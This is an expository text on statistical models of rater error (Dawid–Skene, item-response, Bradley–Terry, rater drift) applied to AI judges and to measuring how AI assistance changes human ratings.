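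Employees of the company that made the AI co-wrote the breast, heart and fetal studies. All three studies had a correct diagnosis to check readers against, but comparisons of AI answers often have no such standard. Without one, researchers can't calculate an AUC, but they can still divide the variation in scores among its sources. Reader studies treat variation in an aid's effect across readers and cases mainly as uncertainty about its average benefit, while in a study of preference shift that variation may be the main result.

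### AI judges in evaluation pipelines

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the theory to evaluations judged by language models. The facets include the items, the wording of the judge's instructions, the choice of judge, and the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Messing treats items and wordings as random, because a benchmark could have used others, and treats judge and temperature as fixed choices by the researcher.

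The main experiment used 141 responses from four chatbots to prompts about hazards such as self-harm and violent crime. Three AI judges labelled each response safe or unsafe eight times under every combination of five wordings and three temperatures, producing 50,760 labels. The item×judge interaction accounted for 43.9% of the variance, while wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The judges disagreed more about which responses were unsafe than about how many were.

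In this kind of evaluation, as when human raters evaluate a model, the aim is usually to estimate the model's average score, so differences between items become a source of error. In the invented example, the average score over 200 items from five raters on one occasion has a standard error of 0.17. An analyst who calculated the standard error only from the spread of the item averages would report 0.05. With 2,000 items, that estimate would fall below 0.02, but the true standard error would still be 0.17, because severe raters and unusual sessions affect every item. Messing found the same pattern in simulations, where conventional confidence intervals became less trustworthy as the number of items grew.

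According to the D study, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Three judges, five wordings and eight repeats of each label would reduce it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost. Most of the repeated labels were therefore poor value. Messing notes, however, that one language model produced all the wordings, so they may vary less than wordings written by different researchers.

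The exact shares are less certain than the general advice. The labels were 94% "safe", and the item×judge share rose from 44% to 87% on the log-odds scale. The share also depended on the judges. In a further check, it was 23.8% for three models of mixed strength and 60.6% for three leading commercial models. Three judges are too few to represent AI judges in general. Having so few conditions also caused a problem in Messing's simulations. When a facet had only about three, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 80% to 90% of the time, though a form of bootstrapping corrected this.

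Messing also compared AI judges with people. Nine human raters decided which country each of 50 texts favoured, and three AI judges did the same under 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature. A single combination matched the human majority 76.3% of the time on average (range 66% to 84%). Averaging over judges and temperatures, as the D study recommended, raised agreement to 80%. The AI judges tended to be less accurate on items where the combinations disagreed more, with a correlation of −0.68 between an item's variance and its accuracy. However, averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

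## Dawid–Skene models: estimating each rater's errors

Variance components measure how much raters disagree, but not which mistakes each rater tends to make. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the rates of those mistakes without knowing the right answers. They were studying errors in patients' medical records, and their model is now a standard tool for combining labels from crowds of raters.

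### Confusion matrices

The model assumes that each item belongs to one true class, which nobody observes directly, and that the classes match the labels raters can give. If raters label answers "harmful" or "harmless", every answer is truly one or the other under this assumption.

Each rater has a *confusion matrix*, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each label. Each cell holds the probability that the rater gives that label to an item of that class. A perfect rater has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

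These matrices contain more information than an accuracy score. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted the model to five dentists' diagnoses of tooth decay from X-rays alone. By the model's estimates, one dentist recognised 41% of the decayed teeth and wrongly flagged 1% of the healthy ones. Another recognised 91% but wrongly flagged 31%. A report of decay from the first dentist is therefore strong evidence, much stronger than one from the second.

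To write the model down, let π(*k*) be the share of items in class *k*, and let θ₁(*k*, *y*) be the probability that rater 1 gives label *y* to an item of class *k*. If three raters give an item the labels *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, the probability of those labels is:

sum over all classes *k* of π(*k*) × θ₁(*k*, *y*₁) × θ₂(*k*, *y*₂) × θ₃(*k*, *y*₃)

Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent given the item's true class, an assumption called *conditional independence*. Each item's likelihood is a sum over its possible true classes, and the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these sums. Fitting the model means finding the class shares and confusion matrices that maximize this likelihood.

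### The EM algorithm

If we knew the true classes, we could count each rater's errors. If we knew the confusion matrices, we could work out the probable classes. The *expectation–maximisation* (EM) algorithm gets around this circularity by alternating between the two:

1. Start with a guess about each item, usually its share of the votes. An item with two As and one B starts as 67% A.
2. Estimate the class shares and confusion matrices by counting, with each item split between classes according to its current probabilities (the M-step).
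3. Use the new estimates to recalculate each item's class probabilities with Bayes' rule (the E-step).
4. Repeat the last two steps until the likelihood stops rising.

Suppose three raters have current estimated accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 on both classes, A and B, and the classes are equally common. The raters vote A, B and B on an item. If the item is an A, the first rater is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.108. If it is a B, the votes have probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.042. The probability that the item is an A is therefore 0.108 ÷ (0.108 + 0.042), or 0.72, although the majority voted for B.

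In the next M-step, this item adds 0.72 to the first rater's count of As labelled A and 0.28 to their count of Bs labelled A. The 0.72 also depends on the class shares. If only a quarter of all items were As, the same votes would give A a probability of 0.46.

Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". It never lowers the likelihood, but Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, warn that it may settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Analysts can guard against this by trying several starting points or including some items with known answers.

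Majority voting mislabeled 34.9%, 21.3% and 10.3% of items in three crowdsourced datasets that Ibrahim and colleagues review, and the Dawid–Skene model reduced these error rates to 30.0%, 12.0% and 7.3%. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a similar gain of six to seven percentage points over majority voting. However, its raters were simulated to make independent errors, which the model assumes, so the test suited the model.

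### The anaesthetists

Dawid and Skene's data came from five anaesthetists, who read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated every form three times, several weeks apart.

When Pullin and colleagues refitted the model, most errors were between neighbouring categories. The second anaesthetist, for example, put about 31% of category 2 patients in category 3. For 40 of the 45 patients, the combined ratings left almost no doubt about the category.

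The first anaesthetist gave 32 patients the same rating all three times and never changed a rating by more than one point. But if the dataset lists the sessions in order, nine ratings changed between the first and second sessions, and eight of them went up. Seven of those eight returned to their original value in the third session. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 8–1 only about 4% of the time, so the anaesthetist may have been using the scale differently in the second session. The model has one confusion matrix for all three sessions, and neither the original analysis nor the newer one allows for time, so a temporary change in severity counts as random error.

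The model also treats the three ratings as independent evidence about the patient. If the anaesthetist misread an ambiguous form the same way each time, the mistake would count three times.

### Learning accuracy without the answers

Agreement between pairs of raters is enough to estimate how accurate each rater is, even when the true labels are unknown. Suppose each rater is equally accurate on both classes, and define a rater's skill as twice their accuracy minus 1, so that a rater who guesses scores 0 and a perfect rater scores 1. If two raters' errors are independent, their rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement equals the product of their skills.

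Say that raters 1 and 2 agree on 66% of items, raters 1 and 3 on 58%, and raters 2 and 3 on 54%. The products of their skills are then 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of rater 1's skill:

0.32 × 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 0.64

Rater 1's skill is therefore 0.8, which means an accuracy of 0.9. The same method gives accuracies of 0.7 and 0.6 for the other two raters. With only the first two raters, we would know only that the product of their skills is 0.32. They could have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7, or both could have an accuracy of 0.78.

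A model is *identified* if only one set of parameter values could have produced the distribution of the data. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, show that three raters are enough to identify the full model for almost all parameter values, and explain why two are not. One exception occurs when one of the three raters labels items without regard to their class, which in effect leaves two raters.

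*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid–Skene model to labels from just two language models. It used 400 human labels to set the starting values and a prior that assumed the language models were usually right. Many different confusion matrices would fit two raters' labels equally well, so the results depend heavily on those starting values and that prior.

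Even with three raters, the skills could all be negative. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 would produce exactly the same agreement as 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 if the names of the two classes were also exchanged. This is called *label swapping*, and with four classes every solution has 24 equivalent versions. Analysts usually choose the version in which raters are right more often than wrong.

That choice can hide a complete reversal of preferences, just as alpha can. If researchers fit one model to the unassisted ratings and another to the assisted ratings, both will show accurate raters, because each defines the true class by what most raters chose. Researchers can detect the reversal only by comparing the estimated classes or using the same true classes for both conditions.

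### Priors and item difficulty

EM often estimates that a rater never makes a particular mistake, just because the rater hasn't made it yet. Bayesian versions avoid this by adding a *prior*, a weak assumption about the confusion matrices. Pullin and colleagues' default prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen each rater label eight items from each class, 60% of them correctly.

The difference can be large for uncertain items. One patient received three ratings of 1 and four of 2. The full Bayesian analysis gave category 2 a probability of 62%, while a method that estimated only the single best set of parameters gave it 98%, which greatly understated the uncertainty.

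*Hierarchical* versions also assume that raters are somewhat alike. The more labels a rater has given, the more their estimated confusion matrix depends on those labels rather than on the group's average.

The original model ignores differences in difficulty between items of the same class. GLAD, a model that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends for labels from language models, sets the probability of a correct label at:

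1 ÷ (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 60% of the time if the easiness is 0.2. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds two more item properties: how well an item separates good raters from bad ones, and how easily raters can guess its answer. Item-response models apply the same ideas to continuous scales.

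Difficulty matters because hard items make raters err together. Suppose five raters are always right on half the items and right 60% of the time on the rest, for an average accuracy of 80%. All five are wrong on about 0.5% of items. A model that gave every item the same 20% error rate would predict 0.03%, and so would greatly underestimate how often unanimous votes are wrong.

### Separate matrices with and without AI assistance

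The most direct way to apply the model to AI assistance is to give each rater two confusion matrices, one for unassisted and one for assisted ratings, while keeping the items' true classes the same. Comparing the matrices shows how the rater's labelling changed for each true class.

In this invented example, a rater who labels answers as harmful or harmless is right 80% of the time on both classes without help:

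| Accuracy on harmful items, assisted | Accuracy on harmless items, assisted | One explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | The rater has better information | The rater copies a perfect AI on half the items |
| 88% | 68% | The rater has become readier to call things harmful | The rater copies an AI on 40% of items, and it flags all the harmful ones and half the harmless ones |
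| 70% | 70% | The display is distracting | The rater copies an AI with 60% accuracy on half the items |
| 80% | 80% | Assistance has no effect | The rater copies an AI with 80% accuracy on half the items |

The last row is the most worrying because the rater's matrix doesn't change even though the AI determines half of the labels. Splitting the assisted matrix by the AI's suggestion solves this problem. If the rater's own mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, this rater will be right on 90% of items when the AI is right and on only 40% when the AI is wrong.

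As in the fetal ultrasound study, these figures mean little without unassisted ratings of the same items. Even with those ratings, the split shows only that the suggestion influenced the rater, not whether the rater deferred or was persuaded.

Estimating two matrices per rater also requires a lot of data. Suppose a rater judges 200 items, with 50 from each class in each condition. Even if researchers knew all the true classes, an estimated rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% on one class would have a standard error of seven percentage points. A hierarchical model can estimate the average change across raters much more precisely than the change in any one of them.

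The true classes have to come from a source other than the assisted ratings, such as experts or unassisted raters. Otherwise, if a large group of raters copies the AI, the estimated "true" classes could just be the AI's answers.

### When raters share their mistakes

Suppose five raters, each with an accuracy of 0.7, all vote for A, and A and B are equally common. If their errors are independent, the probability that A is correct is:

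0.7⁵ ÷ (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.99

But if all five copied one AI suggestion with an accuracy of 0.7, they provide only one vote's worth of evidence, and the probability is 0.7.

The estimated confusion matrices would be wrong as well. Five raters who always copy the same suggestion agree perfectly, so the model can fit their labels best by treating the suggestion as the truth and the raters as flawless. An independent rater whose real accuracy is 90% would match the suggestion on 66% of items, so the model would estimate that rater's accuracy at 66%.

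Shared errors can also reverse the label inferred for a single item. Suppose a rater with an accuracy of 0.8 votes A, and three raters vote B because they copied the same suggestion, which has an accuracy of 0.7. Counting the three copies as independent votes gives B a probability of 0.76, while counting them as one vote gives A a probability of 0.63.

AI judges provide the clearest evidence of how much this matters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

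9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, but would have been right on 99.99% if their errors had been independent. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, close to the best single judge's 71.8%. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected of independent judges, even when Kohli gave these methods the correct answers.

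Some of these errors may be defensible minority readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar overlap on a different task. Of 50 documents that belonged in an "other" category, one language model labelled 15 as assassinations, and a second gave that label to nine of the same 15 and no others. If the errors had been independent, the models would have shared about three. Both models had the same written instructions, so an unclear definition could have caused the shared errors.

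### Models that allow correlated errors

One remedy is to add a term for each pair of raters. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from physics. If *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are the raters' votes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, then within each true class the probability of a set of votes is proportional to:

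exp(sum of *h*ⱼ*v*ⱼ over raters + sum of *W*ⱼₖ*v*ⱼ*v*ₖ over pairs)

Here *h*ⱼ reflects how readily rater *j* votes yes, and a positive *W*ⱼₖ makes it more likely that raters *j* and *k* both vote yes. If the *W* terms are the same for every true class, the best verdict is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for redundant raters. If they differ between classes, the pattern of agreement also provides evidence about the true class.

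Balasubramanian and colleagues give an extreme example in which every judge votes yes half the time regardless of the true class, but the judges tend to vote alike in only one of the two classes. A method that assumes independence can't infer the class from these votes, however many judges there are. A method that uses the pattern of agreement becomes almost perfect as judges are added. Their method also outperformed the classical ones on three real tasks, which involved judging relevance, toxicity and summaries.

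This doesn't contradict Kohli's result, because Kohli tested methods that assume independence, and their failure doesn't show that every method would fail. Kohli also describes CARE, a 2025 method that models correlations between judges and reduced error by up to 25%. Modelling correlation prevents double counting and can make use of informative patterns, but it can't add independent information when nine judges repeat one opinion.

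Another approach puts raters into groups. In a version that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, each group has its own hidden label for every item, which may differ from the true class, and the group's members make independent errors around that label. In a simulation with 80 raters in four groups, methods that estimated the groups first were more accurate than those that ignored them. In an experiment on AI assistance, the researchers know who saw which suggestion, so they can include the suggestion in the model instead of inferring it.

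All these models need more data, because correlations add unknowns. With two labels and three raters, the basic model has seven unknowns: the share of one class and two error rates for each rater. The data supply seven independent proportions, which leaves none for testing whether errors are correlated. A fourth rater raises the number of proportions to 15 but the unknowns to only nine. *Dependent Latent Class Models* (2022) gives conditions under which models with some dependent responses are still identified.

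A simple check is to simulate new ratings from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones. If raters are unanimous far more often in the real data than in the simulations, their errors are probably not independent.

### Changes over time and repeated ratings

The basic model assumes that a rater's confusion matrix never changes, although raters tire, learn and drift. The simplest extension gives each rater a new matrix for each session. For the anaesthetist who rated the forms three times, each session would require estimating 12 free probabilities from 45 ratings. Only about three of the patients were in category 4, so the estimates for that category would be almost useless.

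A *hidden Markov model* needs fewer parameters. It could give each rater one matrix for a careful state, another for a careless state, and the probabilities of moving between the two states from one session to the next. *A Restricted Latent Class Hidden Markov Model for Polytomous Responses* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a model of hidden traits that change over time can be identified up to label swapping. The model describes traits of people answering questions, so researchers would have to adapt it to rating errors. Ibrahim and colleagues describe hidden Markov versions of Dawid–Skene in which each item's true class depends on the previous item's, as with consecutive words in a sentence, but raters' accuracy doesn't change over time.

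Repeated ratings by one rater need a separate correction for correlated errors, because a person who misjudges an item once is likely to misjudge it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) proposes a beta-binomial model for repeated judgments by language models. The model lets the probability of error vary from item to item, so five identical answers are weaker evidence than they would be if the errors were independent.

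None of these extensions lets the item's true class change between sessions. If both the class and the raters' matrices could change, the model often could not distinguish a new class from a new pattern of errors.

### The AI as a further rater

Researchers can also treat the AI as another rater with its own confusion matrix. Two unassisted people and one AI make three raters, which is enough to identify the model if their errors are independent.

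The AI needs a full confusion matrix because its accuracy can vary greatly between classes. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compared three language models with people who labelled sentences as factual, opinionated or mixed. The models matched the most common human label on 62.7% to 71.1% of sentences. They agreed with people much more often on factual sentences than on opinionated or mixed ones, and each model had its own pattern of errors.

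The AI's vote is useful alongside unassisted ratings, but it can mislead when raters have already seen the AI's suggestion, because adding the vote counts the same opinion again. An analyst could then conclude that people had independently confirmed the AI's judgment when they had only repeated it.

### When there is no single true class

The more basic problem for preference research is that people may disagree without anyone being wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that an objective truth doesn't always exist, for example when people judge sentiment or art.

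Suppose ten raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each pair containing one detailed answer and one cautious one. Seven raters always choose the detailed answer and three always choose the cautious one. The model will estimate that the detailed answer is correct in every pair, that the seven raters are perfect, and that the other three are always wrong, so a vote from one of those three for the cautious answer will count as evidence for the detailed one. Yet all ten raters are completely consistent, and there is no response error in the data.

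Reporting probabilities instead of firm labels doesn't solve this. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) used a Bayesian Dawid–Skene model to assign probabilistic labels to the moral content of texts that human raters had disagreed about substantially. These probabilities describe uncertainty about a single answer, not how many people hold each view. If 100 raters, each with an estimated accuracy of 0.7, split 70–30, the model gives the majority's answer odds of more than 100 trillion to one.

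The same assumption distorts estimates of the effect of AI assistance, because the model treats a real change in preference as a change in the rater's ability to recognise good answers. If a critique persuades one of the seven raters to prefer cautious answers, that rater's estimated accuracy falls from 100% to zero, and it rises from zero to 100% for one of the three who is persuaded to prefer detailed answers.

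One solution is to group raters by their unassisted choices and give each group its own true class for every item. If a rater moves from the detailed group to the cautious group when assisted, the model no longer has to treat the move as an error. The rater might still be copying an AI that favours caution, so a later unassisted rating is needed to see whether the change lasts.

Grouping raters into camps works only if they share a few broad tastes. When preferences are more individual, researchers can give each rater their own true class for every item, meaning the answer that rater actually prefers. Other raters' votes then give little evidence of whether a choice was a mistake, so researchers have to ask the same rater again.

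## Item-response models: separating severity, precision and judged quality

Dawid–Skene models sort items into classes such as harmful and harmless, but quality is often a matter of degree. Item-response models, which come from educational testing, place items and raters on one continuous scale. They separately estimate how good raters think each item is, how severe each rater is, and how precise. Precision is how closely a rater's judgments follow differences in quality rather than varying at random.

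### Putting items and raters on one scale

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960. In a school test, a pupil's chance of getting a question right depends on the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. For ratings, the answer under judgment takes the pupil's place and the rater takes the question's:

log-odds of approval = quality − severity

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of approval to the chance of disapproval, measured in *logits*. Zero logits means a 50% chance of approval, one logit means 73%, and two logits mean 88%. "Quality" here means quality as raters judge it, which may differ from how good the answer really is.

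When one rater judges two answers, the log-odds of approval differ by exactly the difference in quality, because the rater's severity cancels out. This makes it possible to compare answers judged by different raters, as long as the raters have enough items in common.

The Rasch model assumes that all raters are equally precise. The two-parameter model drops this assumption:

log-odds of approval = precision × (quality − severity)

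Test designers call precision *discrimination*. If one answer is a logit above a rater's severity and a second is a logit below, a rater with a precision of 1 approves the first 73% of the time and the second 27%. With a precision of 2, the rates are 88% and 12%. A rater with a precision near zero approves each about half the time.

Specialists in the Rasch tradition leave out the precision parameter. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that the tradition requires the data to fit the model and treats a poor fit as a warning about the raters or the questions. That rule is sensible for designing a test, but AI assistance is likely to change precision, so an experiment on assistance needs to estimate it.

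Most rating scales have more than two points. John Linacre's *many-facet Rasch model* (1989) handles these by comparing each score with the one below it. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* derives it by adding rater severity to an older model for rating scales:

log(probability of score *k* ÷ probability of score *k* − 1) = quality − severity − threshold *k*

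The threshold is the extra difficulty of reaching score *k*. On a three-point scale with thresholds of −1 and 1, a rater with a severity of 0.5 gives an answer with a quality of 1 the top score 33% of the time, and a rater with a severity of −0.5 does so 60% of the time.

Researchers can add further facets in the same way. Sachdeva and Boudol used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. Each question had its own difficulty. When they placed nine language models on the human scale, all nine were less severe than the median person, meaning they more readily rated comments as hateful.

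### Choosing between two answers

The *Bradley–Terry model* applies the same idea to paired comparisons:

log-odds of choosing A over B = quality of A − quality of B

Statisticians developed it to rank competitors in sports, and *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) notes that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, uses a variant. The formula has no term for severity, which cancels out again. It also has no term for precision, so it treats careful and careless raters' choices as equally informative.

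Adding precision turns it into a model of raters:

log-odds of choosing A over B = precision × (quality of A − quality of B)

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) combines choices from raters of differing precision using a closely related formula based on the normal distribution.

Suppose A is 0.5 logits better than B in a rater's eyes. With a precision of 1, the rater chooses A 62% of the time. If AI assistance doubles the rater's precision, the share rises to 73%, although the rater perceives the same gap as before. The share would also rise to 73% if precision stayed the same and the gap grew to one logit. A single pair can't distinguish less noise from a stronger preference, but a range of pairs can. In the last column of this table, A is always the more cautious answer, and AI critiques have made the rater value caution more:

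| Gap in favour of A, unassisted | Share choosing A, unassisted | Precision doubles | Every gap moves 0.5 logits towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Higher precision moves every share further from 50% but never across it. If a rater who usually chose B now usually chooses A, precision alone can't explain the change.

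Copying is harder to rule out. If the AI recommended A every time and the rater copied it 29% of the time, the four shares would be 48%, 64%, 73% and 92%. These are close to the last column except where the rater initially favoured B, so an experiment needs many pairs in which the AI recommends the answer that raters like less.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that another model, CrowdBT, gives each rater a probability of agreeing with the true preference. A rater whose probability is 90% will choose the better answer at most 90% of the time, however large the gap in quality, whereas in the precision model the error rate approaches zero as the gap grows. CrowdBT is therefore a better fit for raters who sometimes click carelessly than the precision model, which suits raters who struggle with close calls.

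### Testing what assistance has changed

Researchers can find out what assistance changes by fitting a series of models to the assisted and unassisted ratings together. The first model keeps everything the same in both conditions. Later models let severity differ, then precision, then the thresholds, and finally the quality of particular items. If a more complex model predicts new ratings no better than a simpler one, there is little evidence for the extra change. Severity should be allowed to differ before item quality, because a general rise in leniency would otherwise look like a separate change in every item.

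The test for particular items comes from efforts to make exams fair. A question shows *differential item functioning* if equally able people from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. In the same way, an AI answer functions differently if assisted and unassisted raters who are equally lenient have different chances of approving it. Adapting a formula that Stanford AIMS Lab gives for tests of AI models, researchers can fit this equation to the ratings of each answer:

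log-odds of approval = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × leniency + *b*₂ × assisted + *b*₃ × leniency × assisted

Here "assisted" is 1 for assisted ratings and 0 for others. If *b*₂ differs from zero and *b*₃ doesn't, assistance has the same effect on strict and lenient raters. If *b*₃ differs from zero, the effect depends on the rater's leniency.

The older *Mantel–Haenszel* method sorts raters into groups of similar leniency, calculates an odds ratio within each group, and combines the ratios without fitting a curve. For example, assistance might raise approval of an answer from 40% to 60% among strict raters and from 80% to 90% among lenient ones. The odds of approval become 2.25 times as high in both groups, so the effect is uniform on the log-odds scale.

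Both methods need an estimate of leniency that doesn't depend on the answer under test, since a changed answer would otherwise distort the comparison. They also produce false alarms. Testing 200 answers at the 5% level would flag about ten even if assistance had no effect.

*Differential rater functioning*, the equivalent for raters, means that a rater is harsher in some identifiable circumstances than in others. Sachdeva and Boudol tested for it by reversing the order of their ten questions and re-estimating each language model's severity, with the comments and questions fixed at their positions on the human scale. Most models became more reluctant to rate comments as hateful, but the change was statistically significant for only four of the nine. The largest change, for GPT-OSS 120B, cut the odds of moving up to the next more hateful response by 46%. An experiment on people could use the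 same analysis, with AI assistance in place of the reversed question order.

A single severity per rater can hide opposite changes on different questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol let severity vary by question, it differed significantly from the language model's general severity in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, far more than chance would produce. The language models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than expected, but were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

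### Drift among essay raters

The basic many-facet model gives each rater one severity for the whole study. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* calls this too strict, because raters' severity fluctuates. Exam boards have studied this for decades, since a pupil's grade shouldn't depend on the day someone marks the essay.

Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, had ten raters score essays by 134 Japanese university students on a five-point scale. Each rater scored all the essays over four days, a quarter of them each day, in a random order. Five more raters followed instructions to behave oddly, which showed whether the model could detect known patterns. The model estimated a separate severity for each rater on each day:

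| Rater | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 9 (the steadiest) | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 |
| Rater 6 | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Rater 4 | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 |
| Rater 11 (following instructions to become harsher) | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

One unit on this scale is 1.7 logits. Rater 4 became 0.58 units (about one logit) harsher between the second and fourth days, which cut the odds of giving an essay the next higher score by 63%. Rater 6 became more lenient by a slightly smaller amount. Each of the other eight ordinary raters varied by at most 0.20 units between their harshest and most lenient days.

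Those smaller changes may not be real. In Uto's simulations with 100 essays and ten raters, the estimated severities typically differed from the true values by 0.16 to 0.24 units. Most of the ordinary raters therefore showed no clear drift. Differences between raters were large, with the harshest and most lenient of the ten 1.38 units apart on the first day.

Uto's model assumes that a rater's severity on one day is probably close to their severity the day before. In the simulations where every rater scored every essay, this reduced the average error in the daily severities from 0.24 to 0.17. The assumption is reasonable for tiredness or practice but less so for AI assistance, which may change severity abruptly when raters start using it. A model built for gradual change could underestimate the jump, so researchers should allow for a separate change at that point.

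Larger studies have also found drift. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reviews a study by Congdon and McQueen in which 16 judges rated 8,285 primary school pupils over seven days. Individual judges' severity differed from day to day. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) reports a study that tracked raters over five periods while their supervisors received feedback. The raters drifted towards the group's average. Without an unassisted group, researchers could mistake such convergence for an effect of AI assistance.

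Drift in individual raters may have little effect on final results. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that scores for some essay traits became slightly harsher over time and others more lenient, but the cumulative effect was less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. In Park's simulations, changes in severity barely affected how accurately a model sorted essays into score categories, while changes in precision mattered more. This makes sense because a model can correct for a rater's severity but can't recover distinctions the rater failed to make.

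### Why anchor items are needed

If assistance raises the ratings of every item equally, the models can't be used to determine whether raters like the answers more or have only become more generous, giving a 4 to answers they would once have given a 3. Subtracting 0.4 logits from every rater's severity has exactly the same effect on the predicted scores as adding 0.4 to every item's quality, so collecting more of these ratings wouldn't help.

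Software handles this by adopting a convention, often that the items' average quality is zero, which can mislead analysts who forget about it. If assistance raises the quality of half the answers by one logit and leaves the rest unchanged, a program that sets the average to zero in both conditions will report that half the answers rose by 0.5 logits, the other half fell by 0.5, and raters became more lenient by 0.5.

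*Anchor items*, which researchers assume don't change between conditions, provide a fixed point for comparison. In an invented example, assistance raises ratings of the anchors by 0.3 logits, of detailed answers by 0.3, and of cautious answers by 0.8. If the anchors' quality is constant, raters have become more lenient by 0.3 logits, so the judged quality of detailed answers hasn't changed and that of cautious answers has risen by 0.5 logits.

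Exam boards use anchors to link raters who would otherwise have no items in common. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, studied an American exam in which each essay normally received only one rating. A panel of experienced raters chose benchmark essays and agreed on their scores. The researchers distributed copies to the other raters during the marking. Each rater's scores for these essays could reveal changes in severity, accuracy or use of the scale.

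*The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* shows that a writing task can also fail as an anchor when raters' severity changes from one year to the next, because the task can seem to have become easier or harder. The solution in that study was to rescore the first year's tests. The equivalent for AI assistance is to mix items from the unassisted round into later sessions.

Anchors are difficult to choose for an experiment on AI assistance, because the assistance could change raters' opinions of them. Researchers could show the anchors without assistance in the middle of an assisted session. This would detect a change in severity that carries over to unassisted items, but not one that occurs only when the AI's comments are on screen. Alternatively, they could show the anchors with comments that only restate the answer, although even these might make an answer seem more thorough.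 Using several anchors helps, because one whose ratings shift differently from the rest will stand out. But if assistance changes opinions of all the anchors equally, that change will be mistaken for a change in severity.

The same ambiguity affects Sachdeva and Boudol's comparison between people and language models. They fixed each comment's hatefulness at the value estimated from human ratings, so if the language models judged every comment to be more hateful than people did, this would appear in the results as lower severity.

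Paired comparisons avoid the problem with severity but have a similar one with precision. Doubling every gap in quality has the same effect on choices as doubling a rater's precision. To tell whether preferences have strengthened overall or noise has fallen, researchers need anchor pairs whose quality gaps they can assume are constant.

### Sparse ratings and poor fit

Raters rarely have time to judge every item. In Uto's simulations, where the essays' true quality had a standard deviation of 1, the average error in estimated quality was 0.32 when every rater scored every essay. It rose to 0.47 with three raters per essay and 0.55 with two.

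It also matters which raters score which items. If two teams share no items, low scores from one team could mean that it is harsher or that it received worse answers. Uto's simulations avoided this by overlapping assignments in a chain, so that raters 1 and 2 might score one essay and raters 2 and 3 the next. In an experiment on AI assistance, the two conditions are strongly linked if each rater works in both and each item is used in both.

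Estimating a rater's precision takes many comparisons. Even if researchers knew that the answers in every pair differed in quality by one logit, they would need 100 comparisons to estimate a precision of 1 with a standard error of 0.23. With 100 comparisons in each condition, they would usually detect a doubling of one rater's precision but would probably miss a 25% increase. When data are sparse, an answer may also win all its comparisons, which makes the standard Bradley–Terry estimate of its quality infinite.

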